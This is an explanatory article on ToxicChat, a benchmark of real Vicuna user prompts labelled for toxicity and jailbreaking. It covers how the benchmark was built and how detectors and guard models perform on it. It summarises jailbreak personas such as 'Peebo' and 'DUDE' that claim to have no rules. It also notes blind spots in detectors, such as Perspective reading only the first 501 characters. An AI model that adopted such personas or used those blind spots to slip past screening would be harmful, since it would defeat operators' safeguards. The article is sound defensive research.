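# ToxicChat: a benchmark for detecting toxic and jailbreaking prompts in real chatbot conversations

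## What ToxicChat contains and how it was built

ToxicChat is a dataset of 10,166 messages that members of the public typed into a chatbot in spring 2023. Each message has one label for whether it is toxic and another for whether it tries to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. Zi Lin, Zihan Wang and five colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built the dataset and presented it in *ToxicChat* (2023) as the first toxicity dataset to come from real conversations between users and an AI system. Developers use the dataset to train and test software that screens messages to chatbots.

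Chatbot operators screen users' messages because a chatbot will often produce content they don't want, such as racist abuse, if a user asks in the right way. They can use a moderation tool, which is any system that scores text for undesired content, to catch bad requests before the model answers them. Many such tools were developed for social media, where people mostly state their views, but chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A request can be objectionable without containing any objectionable words. ToxicChat gives the example of a polite request, ending with thanks, for a ranking of races by IQ.

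A toxic prompt is a user message that the ToxicChat annotators labelled 1 for offensive, hateful, sexual or otherwise undesired content. All other messages are labelled 0. A jailbreaking prompt is a message meant to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, often in harmless-looking words. For example, one user in the dataset persuaded the chatbot to pretend to be "Peebo", a bot that could answer anything and had no ethical restrictions, on the grounds that Peebo was fictional.

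### How to score a detector

Suppose 100 prompts reach a chatbot and 7 of them are toxic. A moderation tool gives each prompt a score, and the operator flags every prompt above some threshold. Say that this flags 5 prompts, 4 of them toxic. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are toxic, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Recall is the share of toxic prompts that the tool flags, here 4 out of 7, or 57%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

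F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.67. People prefer the harmonic mean to a simple average because it stays near the lower of the two values, precision and recall. A tool that flagged only the most blatant toxic prompt would have perfect precision but 14% recall, giving an F1 of 0.25.

Accuracy, the share of prompts a tool classifies correctly, is nearly useless when toxic prompts are this rare. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that a tool answering "safe" to every ToxicChat prompt would be 92.7% accurate.

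Precision, recall and F1 all change with the threshold. If the operator in the example lowers it until the tool flags 12 prompts, 6 of them toxic, recall rises to 86% and precision drops to 50%. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every possible threshold, so it summarises the detector's performance without depending on any one threshold. A perfect detector has an AUPRC of 1. One that scored prompts at random would get about 0.07 here, the same as the share of toxic prompts.

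Lin and colleagues add one more measure, jailbreaking recall, which is the share of jailbreaking prompts that a detector flags as toxic.

### Vicuna and the people who used it

The messages came from the public demo of Vicuna, a chatbot that the research group LMSYS launched on 30 March 2023. Students and faculty from five institutions, including UC Berkeley and UC San Diego, made Vicuna by further training Meta's language model LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post their chats. *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS's launch announcement, put the training cost at around $300 and opened the demo to anyone for non-commercial use. Zi Lin worked on both Vicuna and ToxicChat.

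LMSYS admitted in the same announcement that it had not done enough to guarantee Vicuna's safety, and said it was using OpenAI's moderation API to filter inappropriate user inputs in the demo, which later supplied ToxicChat's data. Lin and Wang's team do not report whether the logs they sampled included messages that this filter had flagged.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations from the Vicuna demo and its sister site, Chatbot Arena, between April and August 2023, a period that overlaps with ToxicChat's by a couple of weeks at most. The sites were free to use without registration, and most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 of the English conversations into twenty clusters by topic. Most of the questions concerned coding and software, but three clusters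 consisted of unsafe topics.

The demo site displayed a notice that the service collected users' dialogue and reserved the right to distribute it under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse material if they credit the source. This notice was the legal basis for reusing the messages. The demo did not identify its users. The Vicuna team also gave the ToxicChat researchers permission for the study.

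### Sampling, cleaning and the trial

Lin and colleagues randomly sampled conversations from 30 March to 12 April 2023, the first two weeks that Vicuna was publicly available. They kept only the first message of each conversation, so the dataset excludes jailbreaks built up over several turns and toxic follow-ups to innocent openings.

The researchers then cleaned the data. They dropped prompts of fewer than three words, because the toxicity of a fragment is hard to judge without context, and removed non-ASCII characters and other noise. They used fastText to identify the language of each prompt and kept the English ones. More than 99% of the released conversations are in English. They replaced e-mail addresses, phone numbers and street addresses with generic placeholders, and removed by hand any other personal data they found.

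Four of the researchers, all fluent in English, labelled the messages themselves rather than send them to crowdworkers, because some personal information might have survived the cleaning. They took their definition of undesired content from a 2019 shared task by Marcos Zampieri and colleagues on offensive language in social media. Although the project's premise is that chatbots are not social media, that premise concerns how users phrase things more than what counts as offensive. The label is 0 or 1, with no subcategories for hate, sex or violence.

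The four annotators began with a trial in which they all labelled the same 720 prompts. Their agreement was 96.11%, and they found 7.22% of the prompts toxic. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because toxic prompts were so rare that two people labelling at random, each marking 7% as toxic, would agree about 87% of the time. If 96.11% is the share of prompts on which the annotators agreed, they disagreed about 28 prompts in a set with only 52 toxic ones. Most of the 720 were easy to label, but much of the difficulty was with prompts that might be toxic, where the dataset most needed accurate labels.

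During the trial, the researchers unexpectedly found that some users were deliberately trying to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content by wrapping the attempt in harmless-looking text. One such message welcomes the chatbot to its new role as DUDE, an AI that can do anything and everything. The researchers suspected that existing detectors would struggle with these messages, and created the second label, for jailbreaking, to track them separately.

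Lin and colleagues call jailbreaking a special case of toxicity, which suggests that every jailbreaking prompt should also be labeled toxic. However, in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count a ToxicChat prompt as harmful if either label is positive, which would be redundant if the toxic label covered every jailbreak.

### The Perspective filter

With one toxic prompt in fourteen, annotators labelling 10,000 prompts would spend most of their time on non-toxic ones. To see whether an existing tool could do part of the work, Lin and colleagues ran the trial prompts through the OpenAI Moderation API and Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool trained on user comments from platforms such as Wikipedia.

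Neither tool could replace the annotators, because no score threshold separated toxic prompts from the rest. But prompts with higher scores were generally more likely to be toxic, and hardly any of the lowest-scoring prompts were toxic. The scores were therefore good enough to filter out the obviously harmless messages.

The procedure had three steps:

1. Sort the 720 trial prompts into bins by score.
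2. Fix a tolerance for error within each bin. At a tolerance of 1%, the researchers could leave 40.27% of the prompts to OpenAI's tool, or 60.71% to Perspective.
3. Turn the choice into a cut-off. They chose Perspective with the 1% tolerance, which put the cut-off at a score of 10^−1.43, or about 0.037, and treated every prompt below it as non-toxic.

(Anyone who looks up the percentages will find them introduced as the share of data "pending human annotation". The surrounding discussion treats them as the share left to the tool, and that must be right, because they rise as the tolerance loosens. At 10%, OpenAI's figure is 90.69%.)

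The cut-off is very low. The researchers later used the recommended threshold of 0.7, nearly twenty times higher, when they tested Perspective as a detector. From the trial, they estimated that the filter missed 1 toxic prompt in 48, which they considered acceptable. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single miss. By an ordinary binomial calculation, the true miss rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 11%. The total of 48 is also puzzling, since 7.22% of 720 is 52, and Lin and colleagues do not explain the missing four.

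In the first stage of construction, the filter reduced the number of prompts people had to label from 7,599 to 2,931. The researchers then labelled another 2,756 prompts by hand to enrich the test set. After a final check, they removed some material they judged unsuitable for release.

| | Prompts | Marked non-toxic by the filter | Labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 7,599 | 4,668 | 2,931 |
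| Second stage | 2,756 | 0 | 2,756 |
| Released dataset | 10,166 | 4,532 | 5,634 |

The 4,532 in the bottom row comes from subtraction. Lin and colleagues say the filter saved around 60% of the annotation work, which is true of the first stage. Over both stages the saving was closer to 45%, so a little under half of the labels in ToxicChat are based on a low Perspective score rather than an annotator's judgement.

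### How many people judged each prompt

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how the 5,634 human-annotated prompts were labelled. In the first, the final label was decided by a strict majority vote, which required at least three annotators to agree. In the second, only two annotators saw each prompt, too few for such a vote, and the team later discussed all the conflicting labels until everyone agreed.

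The annotators most likely used the vote only for the 720-prompt trial, which all four labelled, and the two-person procedure for everything after it, though Lin and colleagues do not say so. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced a language model for screening chatbot inputs and outputs, says that ToxicChat's labels came from a strict majority of at least three annotators and that this reduces label noise. But if only the trial used the vote, most of the human labels came from two annotators, who discussed the prompts they disagreed on. That is a respectable way to label data, but the two would not have discussed a prompt they had both misjudged in the same direction.

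As their one safeguard against shared mistakes, the researchers used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to look through the prompts labeled non-toxic for toxic ones that the annotators had missed. This check did not cover prompts labeled toxic, so it could not catch any that had been given that label by mistake. The researchers checked the jailbreaking labels in the same way.

### Counts, licence and versions

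In the paper, 7.10% of the 10,166 prompts are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaking. In an October 2023 post on the LMSYS blog, also titled *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) give 7.18% and 1.78%, a difference of about eight toxic prompts and three jailbreaking ones. Either way, the dataset has a little over 700 toxic prompts and about 180 jailbreaking prompts, so jailbreaking recall on the test half is measured on roughly 90 messages.

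The 4,532 prompts below the filter's cut-off all count as non-toxic, so all the toxic prompts are in the human-annotated portion, where they make up roughly 13%. The researchers split the whole dataset at random into equal halves for training and testing, but computed their own results only on the human-annotated portion of the test half. They reasoned that the prompts below the cut-off were so likely to be harmless that including them would barely affect the assessment of a model.

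ToxicChat's licence is CC-BY-NC-4.0, which permits non-commercial reuse with credit. This is narrower than the licence in the demo's notice to users. Lin and colleagues ask people who download the data not to try to identify anyone in it, and to report any personal information that remains. Before releasing it, they considered the risk that someone could use the toxic text to train a toxic model, or study the dataset to find messages that get past detectors trained on it. They decided that the need for the dataset outweighed these risks, because popular chatbots at the time either had no safety measures or relied on tools that did badly in their tests. As a precaution, they planned an access-request form.

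ToxicChat has more than one release. *GradSafe* (2024), a paper on detecting jailbreaking prompts, reports results on the official test set of "ToxicChat-1123", with AUPRC as its main measure. By then, ToxicChat's developers had moved to a newer release. They trained a moderation model in January 2024, and LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* gives the model's results on the test set of "ToxicChat (0124)". The numbers in the release names probably stand for November 2023 and January 2024.

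Researchers still use version 0124. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained and tested on it in October 2026 for *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Hsu and colleagues give the clearest description of its test half. They kept only the human-annotated prompts and counted 2,853, of which 362 were harmful under their either-label rule and 2,491 were safe. Alderete and colleagues instead scored their models on all 10,165 prompts in their copy, which was one fewer than the official total, and 7.3% of those prompts were toxic.

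LMSYS does not list what changed between the two releases in the model card. If one detector is scored on 1123 and another on 0124, their scores may therefore differ because of the data as well as the detectors. The same is true if one is scored on the human-annotated prompts and the other on the full set, where harmless messages are far more common.

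## Tests of social-media detectors on chatbot prompts

When a user asks a chatbot for something toxic, such as a ranking of races by IQ, the offensive text may appear only in the chatbot's answer. A detector trained on toxic social media posts, which contain the offensive text themselves, may therefore find little in the prompt that it can recognize as toxic.

Role-play prompts are even harder to detect. In one of ToxicChat's examples, the user tells the chatbot that it is the novelist Stephen King and may swear whenever it likes. The prompt attacks nobody, and is a problem only because of what the user hopes to get the chatbot to say next.

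Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that develops Perspective API, defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). This definition fits group discussions better than chatbot conversations, where the user is the only person present. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it can miss the worst part of a long jailbreaking prompt if that part comes at the end.

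### The 2023 baseline test

Lin and colleagues ran four existing detectors on the test half of ToxicChat. Two were the commercial tools from their annotation trial, OpenAI Moderation and Perspective. The other two were the free models HateBERT, trained on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities, and ToxDectRoberta, trained on tweets. OpenAI Moderation is only partly a social-media detector, because OpenAI also trained it on data from its own products.

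The researchers used the recommended settings to avoid tuning the detectors to their own dataset. These were the OpenAI tool's yes-or-no output and a threshold of 0.7 for Perspective. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaking recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9 | 22.4 | 34.6 | 8.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| HateBERT | 6.3 | 77.3 | 11.6 | 60.5 |
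| Perspective API | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

For every 100 toxic prompts, OpenAI's tool caught about 12 and raised about 2 false alarms. Perspective caught about 3. ToxDectRoberta did best but still missed more than three quarters of the toxic prompts.

These results are poor, partly because of the thresholds. OpenAI's and Perspective's tools scored low because they flagged almost nothing, though they were usually right when they did flag a prompt. A tool that flagged all 2,853 human-annotated test prompts would have an F1 of about 23, which is higher than either commercial tool's score.

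Perspective's F1 of 5.3, measured at a threshold of 0.7, also understates how informative its scores were. At that threshold it missed 97 in 100 toxic prompts, but at the far lower threshold used for the annotation filter it missed an estimated 1 in 48. Neither threshold is much use to a chatbot operator, since the lower one would also have flagged well over a third of all messages. A threshold between the two might have raised F1 considerably, but Lin and colleagues did not report AUPRC, which would have shown how well each tool ranked the prompts.

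The baseline table is now mostly of historical interest, and newer models do far better on ToxicChat. *WildGuard* (2024), which presents a later moderation model, retested OpenAI's tool and reports an F1 of 25.4 on ToxicChat, compared with 79.0 on prompts that OpenAI had labelled itself. Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Even before that, nobody could be sure of reproducing Perspective's results in the table, because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a changelog, as Hartmann and colleagues complain.

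### Two checks on the baseline figures

Lin and colleagues do not say how many jailbreaking prompts were in their test set, so the counts here are calculated from the published recall percentages. If Perspective caught exactly one jailbreaking prompt, only a total of 86 such prompts reproduces all four detectors' jailbreaking recalls. In that case, OpenAI's tool caught 9, HateBERT 52 and ToxDectRoberta 7.

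With so few prompts, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 19% for OpenAI's tool and from 4% to 16% for ToxDectRoberta. The two differ by only two prompts, so it would be unwise to call either better at catching jailbreaks. HateBERT's interval, from 50% to 70%, is well above the others, but its row has a different problem.

The precision and recall figures fit a test set with 366 toxic prompts, of which HateBERT caught 283. If those 283 were 6.3% of everything it flagged, it flagged about 4,500 prompts. Lin and colleagues say that they scored the detectors on the human-annotated portion, which has only 2,853. Even a detector that flagged every harmless prompt in that portion, along with the 283 toxic ones, would have a precision of about 10%. HateBERT's row therefore seems to cover the whole test half of 5,083 prompts, and its F1 is not strictly comparable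 with those of the OpenAI and ToxDectRoberta rows if they cover only the human-annotated portion. (Perspective's row would be the same either way, because every prompt below the filter's cut-off is also below 0.7.)

On this reading, HateBERT flagged 89% of the harmless prompts and only 77% of the toxic ones, which is worse than flagging at random. A set-up mistake, such as swapped output labels, could produce this result. But HateBERT would still perform poorly with the labels swapped back, catching 83 of the 366 toxic prompts at a precision of about 14%.

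HateBERT also performed poorly on text unrelated to chatbots. *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) tested it on three collections of human-written hate speech, much of it free of slurs and swearwords. Its probability of scoring a random hateful text above a random harmless one was between 0.47 and 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. Its failure on ToxicChat is therefore weak evidence of a gap between social media and chatbots, since it could barely detect implicit hate elsewhere.

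### One model, eight training sets

The four detectors differ in design, size and threshold as well as training data, so Lin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the same small language model, roberta-base, on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. They used six outside datasets, a combination of all six, and the training half of ToxicChat. They cut the outside datasets to a similar size and trained each version five times with different random seeds.

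Three of the six came from familiar sources: tweets labelled for hate speech (HSTA), online comments from a Jigsaw competition, and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The other three need more introduction:

- RealToxicityPrompts consists of about 100,000 sentence snippets from the web. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) explains that its toxicity scores come from Perspective API, and that its creators chose the snippets to cover the whole range of scores.
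- ToxiGen has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated them with OpenAI's GPT-3. Half are meant to be toxic, and 98.2% contain no slurs or swearwords.
- ConvAbuse contains messages that people sent to three older chatbots.

The table gives the average over the five runs, with the standard deviation of F1 in brackets.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaking recall |
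|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 |
| HSTA tweets | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 (2.5) | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 (4.3) | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 (1.8) | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 (1.4) | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 (8.0) | 32.3 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 (0.9) | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 (1.2) | 83.5 |

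Training on ToxicChat gives an F1 score more than 20 points higher than training on any of the other datasets, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. The ranking of the rest is less certain. ConvAbuse appears to be the best of them, which would make sense because it also contains chatbot conversations, but its results varied so much between runs that it may be no better than RealToxicityPrompts.

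Two of the comparisons have little value. One uses film reviews, which are an odd source for learning toxicity, and Lin and colleagues do not explain how the reviews got toxicity labels, so the zero is unsurprising. The other uses tweets that may come from a different collection from the one Lin and colleagues cite. They cite a 2016 paper by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy and describe 31,935 tweets, 7% of them hateful, but Hartvigsen and colleagues list Waseem's 2016 data as 16,914 tweets, 31.7% of them hateful.

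The model trained on RealToxicityPrompts learned from Perspective's scores, yet it reached an F1 of 47.7, compared with 5.3 for Perspective itself at its recommended threshold. It is unlikely to be that much better than Perspective at recognizing toxic chatbot prompts. It probably flagged text more readily because toxic text was more common in its training data than in real conversations. This is another reason to think that Perspective's low score was largely due to the choice of threshold.

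### Why ToxiGen catches jailbreaks

The model trained on ToxiGen caught 80.0% of the jailbreaking prompts, almost as many as the one trained on ToxicChat, although it was poor at detecting toxic prompts in general. It caught so many jailbreaking prompts partly because it flagged so many prompts overall. For every 100 toxic prompts in the test set, it caught about 61 and wrongly flagged about 240 non-toxic ones. Half of ToxiGen is toxic, a far higher share than in chatbot messages, so a model trained on it predicts toxicity too often.

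Over-flagging can't fully explain why the model caught so many jailbreaking prompts, because it flagged only half as large a share of the human-annotated portion (roughly 1,100 prompts, or 39%). ToxiGen's toxic statements rarely contain rude words, so the model had to learn to detect toxicity without them, which probably helped it catch politely worded jailbreaks. This is a guess, since Lin and colleagues did not analyse individual errors. The model is wrong four times out of five when it flags a prompt, so an operator could not use it.

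Among detectors trained on the other outside datasets, those that caught any toxic prompts had lower recall on jailbreaks than on toxic prompts overall. Lin and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are probably even harder for a transferred detector than other toxic prompts. The detector trained on the combined dataset had a jailbreaking recall of only 5.1%, even though that dataset included all the ToxiGen material.

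The 83.5% figure for the model trained on ToxicChat also calls for some caution. Its standard deviation of 2.5 points measures only variation between random seeds, and with 86 prompts the sampling error is about 8 points in either direction. If users were copying popular jailbreaks from one another, the random split would also have put near-identical prompts in both the training and test halves, and the model could have recognised them. Lin and colleagues do not mention removing such copies.

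### Language or labelling policy

Lin and colleagues take the 20-point gap as evidence that older toxicity datasets do not transfer well to chatbot conversations, which are a different domain. Every version had the same architecture and a similar amount of training data, so the gap must come mainly from the content of that data, but the datasets differ in more than their language.

The most important difference is the labelling policy, the written or implicit rules that decide which prompts count as toxic. The same four researchers labelled both halves of ToxicChat. A model trained on one half learns how they decide borderline cases, such as how explicit a requested story must be to count as sexual content, and this raises its score on the other half. A model trained on ConvAbuse learned other people's rules, so it could handle chatbot prompts well and still lose points wherever the rules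 differ.

The researchers could have separated the two effects by relabelling an outside dataset according to ToxicChat's rules or by asking new annotators to label the test half, but they did neither. The closest thing to a separate test comes from *WildGuard*, whose developers trained their model on a mixture of synthetic prompts, prompts written by annotators, and prompts from real chatbot users. When they left out the real users' prompts, F1 on ToxicChat fell from 70.8 to 60.5, while the results on most of their other tests hardly changed. When they left out the plain synthetic prompts instead, F1 on ToxicChat rose to 75.3. This suggests that exposure to real users' language matters, even without ToxicChat's own labels. The 10-point drop is not an exact measure of the language effect, because removing the prompts also removed their labels.

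The amount of training data also matters. Lin and colleagues say in their introduction that the model trained on ToxicChat beats even models trained on datasets ten times larger, but the published comparison can't support this, because they had cut the larger datasets down. An earlier experiment suggests that the cut may have affected the result. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) compared training on their own chatbot data with training on Wikipedia comments. BERT, a language model similar to roberta-base, scored 88.9 when trained on the chatbot data and 83.7 when trained on a similar number of Wikipedia comments. With the full Wikipedia set, about 40 times larger, its score rose to 88.4. A simpler classifier scored higher with the full Wikipedia set (87.2) than with the chatbot data (84.4).

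These scores average the F1 for abusive and non-abusive messages, so they are not comparable with the ToxicChat figures. Insults to a chatbot are also much closer to Wikipedia insults than jailbreaking prompts are, so a bigger dataset might help less with ToxicChat. Still, Lin and colleagues have shown only that ToxicChat is better than the same amount of older data, not that older data is inadequate.

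### Adding the chatbot's replies

A moderation tool could also check the chatbot's reply. A refusal from Vicuna would suggest a problem with the prompt, and if Vicuna answered a toxic prompt, its answer might be openly toxic and easier to detect. Lin and colleagues tested this by training roberta-base on the users' prompts, on Vicuna's replies, and on both together.

| Text given to the model | F1 | Jailbreaking recall |
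|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 72.1 | 83.5 |
| Reply only | 63.3 | 54.4 |
| Prompt and reply | 72.6 | 82.8 |

Adding the replies raised F1 by half a point and lowered jailbreaking recall by slightly less than a point. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that, contrary to their expectations, replies might not help. In their introduction, however, they write that the chatbot's output can help to recognise jailbreaks. Nothing in the table supports this, and the sentence may be left over from an earlier draft.

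The chatbot's replies could help only so much, because the annotators labelled the prompts. A toxic prompt keeps its label even if the chatbot gives a harmless answer, though an operator might be happy with that outcome. More surprisingly, a model given only the replies scored 63.3, higher than any model trained on outside datasets. Part of the benefit of training on ToxicChat must therefore come from something other than users' phrasing, such as the topics they raise or the annotators' labelling policy.

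### Was ToxicChat the first?

Two years before ToxicChat came out, Cercas Curry and colleagues presented ConvAbuse as, to their knowledge, the first public dataset of human-machine conversations for detecting abuse. Lin and colleagues make much the same claim for ToxicChat, calling it the first toxicity dataset based on real-world conversations between users and AI.

ConvAbuse consists of 6,837 labelled examples of things that users said to three conversational agents, with the preceding turns as context. Lin and colleagues, who trained a model on it, wrongly describe it as containing the agents' toxic outputs. One agent was a voice-based social chatbot from Amazon's Alexa competition, another tried to persuade people to buy carbon offsets for their flights, and the third was a version of ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. Eight gender studies students labelled the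 messages, and at least three judged each one. The public release leaves out the Alexa data for privacy reasons but still has about 4,000 examples from real users.

ToxicChat was not the first dataset of toxic messages from real people to AI systems, but it may be the first built from conversations with a chatbot based on a large language model. Users of older chatbots mostly abused the chatbot itself, which was the target of 92% of the abuse in ConvAbuse, and much of this was sexual harassment. Toxic prompts to Vicuna were often attempts to get it to write toxic text, such as a racist essay, which ELIZA could not do.

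## Llama Guard and later guard models on ToxicChat

A guard model is a moderation tool built from a language model to screen a chatbot's inputs, outputs or both. Meta released one of the first, Llama Guard, in December 2023 and tested it on ToxicChat, among other tests. Many developers have since tested their own guard models on ToxicChat, and their published F1 scores range from about 7 to 85. Much of that range comes from differences in training data and test set-up.

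### How Llama Guard scores a prompt

Meta made Llama Guard by further training Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to classify text. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of unsafe categories, a conversation, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's, and the required output format. The first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. In an example from *Llama Guard*, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

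A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token. The probability that the first token is "unsafe" therefore serves as a score between 0 and 1, and an operator can set a threshold on it. Varying the threshold produces a precision-recall curve, while the verdict alone would give only one point on it.

For training data, Meta took the opening messages from conversations in an Anthropic dataset and generated replies with one of its own models. Its in-house red team, whose job is to probe systems for failures, labelled the 13,997 examples. Meta trained on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. The labels cover six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

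The category list is part of the input, so an operator can change the policy without retraining the model. To train the model to use the list, Meta sometimes deleted the violated categories from a training example and changed its label to "safe".

### Meta's results

Meta tested the model on ToxicChat zero-shot, with a brief description of the dataset's policy in the input but no labelled examples. OpenAI's tool and Perspective return a score for each category, so Meta used the highest. The table gives AUPRC for classifying prompts.

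| Tool | ToxicChat | OpenAI's test set | Meta's own test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.626 | 0.847 | 0.945 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.588 | 0.856 | 0.764 |
| Perspective API | 0.532 | 0.787 | 0.728 |

Llama Guard scored highest on ToxicChat by a small margin. Perspective's score of 0.532 is far better than chance, which confirms that its F1 of 5.3 in Lin and colleagues' test was mostly due to the threshold.

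Llama Guard scores much lower on ToxicChat than on Meta's test set, and the main reason is probably that the two datasets use different labelling policies. The people who labelled Meta's test set also labelled Llama Guard's training data, using the same six categories. Criminal planning makes up 58% of the unsafe prompts in Meta's data, whereas the ToxicChat annotators started from a definition of offensive language. For example, a prompt that asks the chatbot to swear like Stephen King fits none of Meta's categories.

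Describing ToxicChat's policy in the input can close only some of this gap. On OpenAI's test set, Meta found that adding OpenAI's categories to the input raised Llama Guard's AUPRC from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872.

Part of the gap is unrelated to policy, because AUPRC depends on how common unsafe prompts are. They make up 48% of Meta's data, so even random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.48 there. The other two tools, which weren't trained on Meta's labels, scored 0.18 and 0.20 lower on ToxicChat than on Meta's data, while Llama Guard scored 0.32 lower. By that rough comparison, a little over a third of Llama Guard's drop comes from losing the advantage of its own labelling policy, and the rest from ToxicChat being harder for all three tools.

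### The effect of training on ToxicChat

Meta also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data, and did the same with the original Llama 2 7B. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to match Llama 2 trained on all of it. That is about 1,000 prompts, of which roughly 70 would be toxic. Meta's earlier training had evidently taught the model something about unsafe prompts that carried over to a different policy, and a small number of examples was enough to adjust it. (The version that Meta released does not include this fine-tuning.)

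*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) measures the benefit of ToxicChat's training data. Its method adds trainable weights to the chatbot's own model. The operator switches these weights on to screen messages and off to generate replies. They add only a few million parameters, compared with nearly seven billion for Llama Guard, so the method could run on a phone.

| Model | Trained on | AUPRC on ToxicChat |
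|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta's data | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard, fine-tuned | Meta's data, then ToxicChat | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | ToxicChat | 0.78 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3 8B | ToxicChat | 0.90 |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's test set | 0.39 |

The last two rows use the same chatbot model and the same method, but the AUPRC falls from 0.90 to 0.39 when the training data comes from OpenAI's set instead of ToxicChat. This drop exaggerates the effect of the labelling policy, because the training data also differs in other ways. OpenAI's set has only 1,680 prompts, about a third as many as ToxicChat's training half, and it contains no chatbot replies, while the ToxicChat version of LoRA-Guard learned from prompts and replies together. The 0.39 is also unstable, since it is the median of three training runs whose results differed by up to 0.30.

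Transfer in the other direction worked much better. LoRA-Guard trained on ToxicChat scored 0.81 on OpenAI's set, close to the 0.82 it scored after training on that set. Elesedy and colleagues suggest that ToxicChat may contain the kinds of harm found in OpenAI's data and others missing from it, such as jailbreaks.

Training on ToxicChat also explains why LMSYS's own ToxicChat-T5-Large, an old, small model with 770 million parameters, still does well. Its F1 of 82.2 is higher than that of many larger and later guard models.

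### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduced guard models from Alibaba's Qwen Team, has the widest comparison. *HaloGuard 1.0* (July 2026) introduced two guard models from the company Astroware AI and compared them with many of the same competitors. The table gives F1 scores on ToxicChat from both reports.

| Guard model | Parameters | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | *HaloGuard 1.0* |
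|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 53.8 | – |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 8B | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7B | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| ShieldGemma | 27B | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| NemoGuard | 8B | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 8B | 82.8 | – |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8B | – | 83.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4B | – | 84.5 |

Qwen3Guard has two scores because it classifies prompts as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Loose mode does far better on ToxicChat, whose annotators, according to the Qwen Team, were more permissive than those of most other benchmarks. The Qwen Team's headline average uses the better mode for each benchmark, which slightly overstates the model's performance, since an operator would have to choose a mode without knowing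 the correct labels.

The scores that appear in both reports match to the decimal, so HaloGuard's developers probably copied them, but they left out Qwen3Guard's loose mode. They say their 4B model beats the strongest competitor on ToxicChat by 8.9 points, which is its lead over NemoGuard. Its lead over Qwen3Guard in loose mode is 1.7 points, which could easily be chance because the test half has only about 360 toxic prompts.

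HaloGuard's developers generated most of their training data from a written set of safety rules, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic. They also drew on 5,082 records from ToxicChat's training half as examples of how real users phrase things. Even so, both HaloGuard models score lower on ToxicChat than on the other six benchmarks. The 4B model scores at least 87 on each of those six.

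Some recent guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 79.05 for the 7B version of a model trained to keep its verdict consistent with its reasoning, and 78.79 for GuardReasoner 8B, an earlier model of the same type. Both models were trained on GuardReasonerTrain, which includes ToxicChat data according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026).

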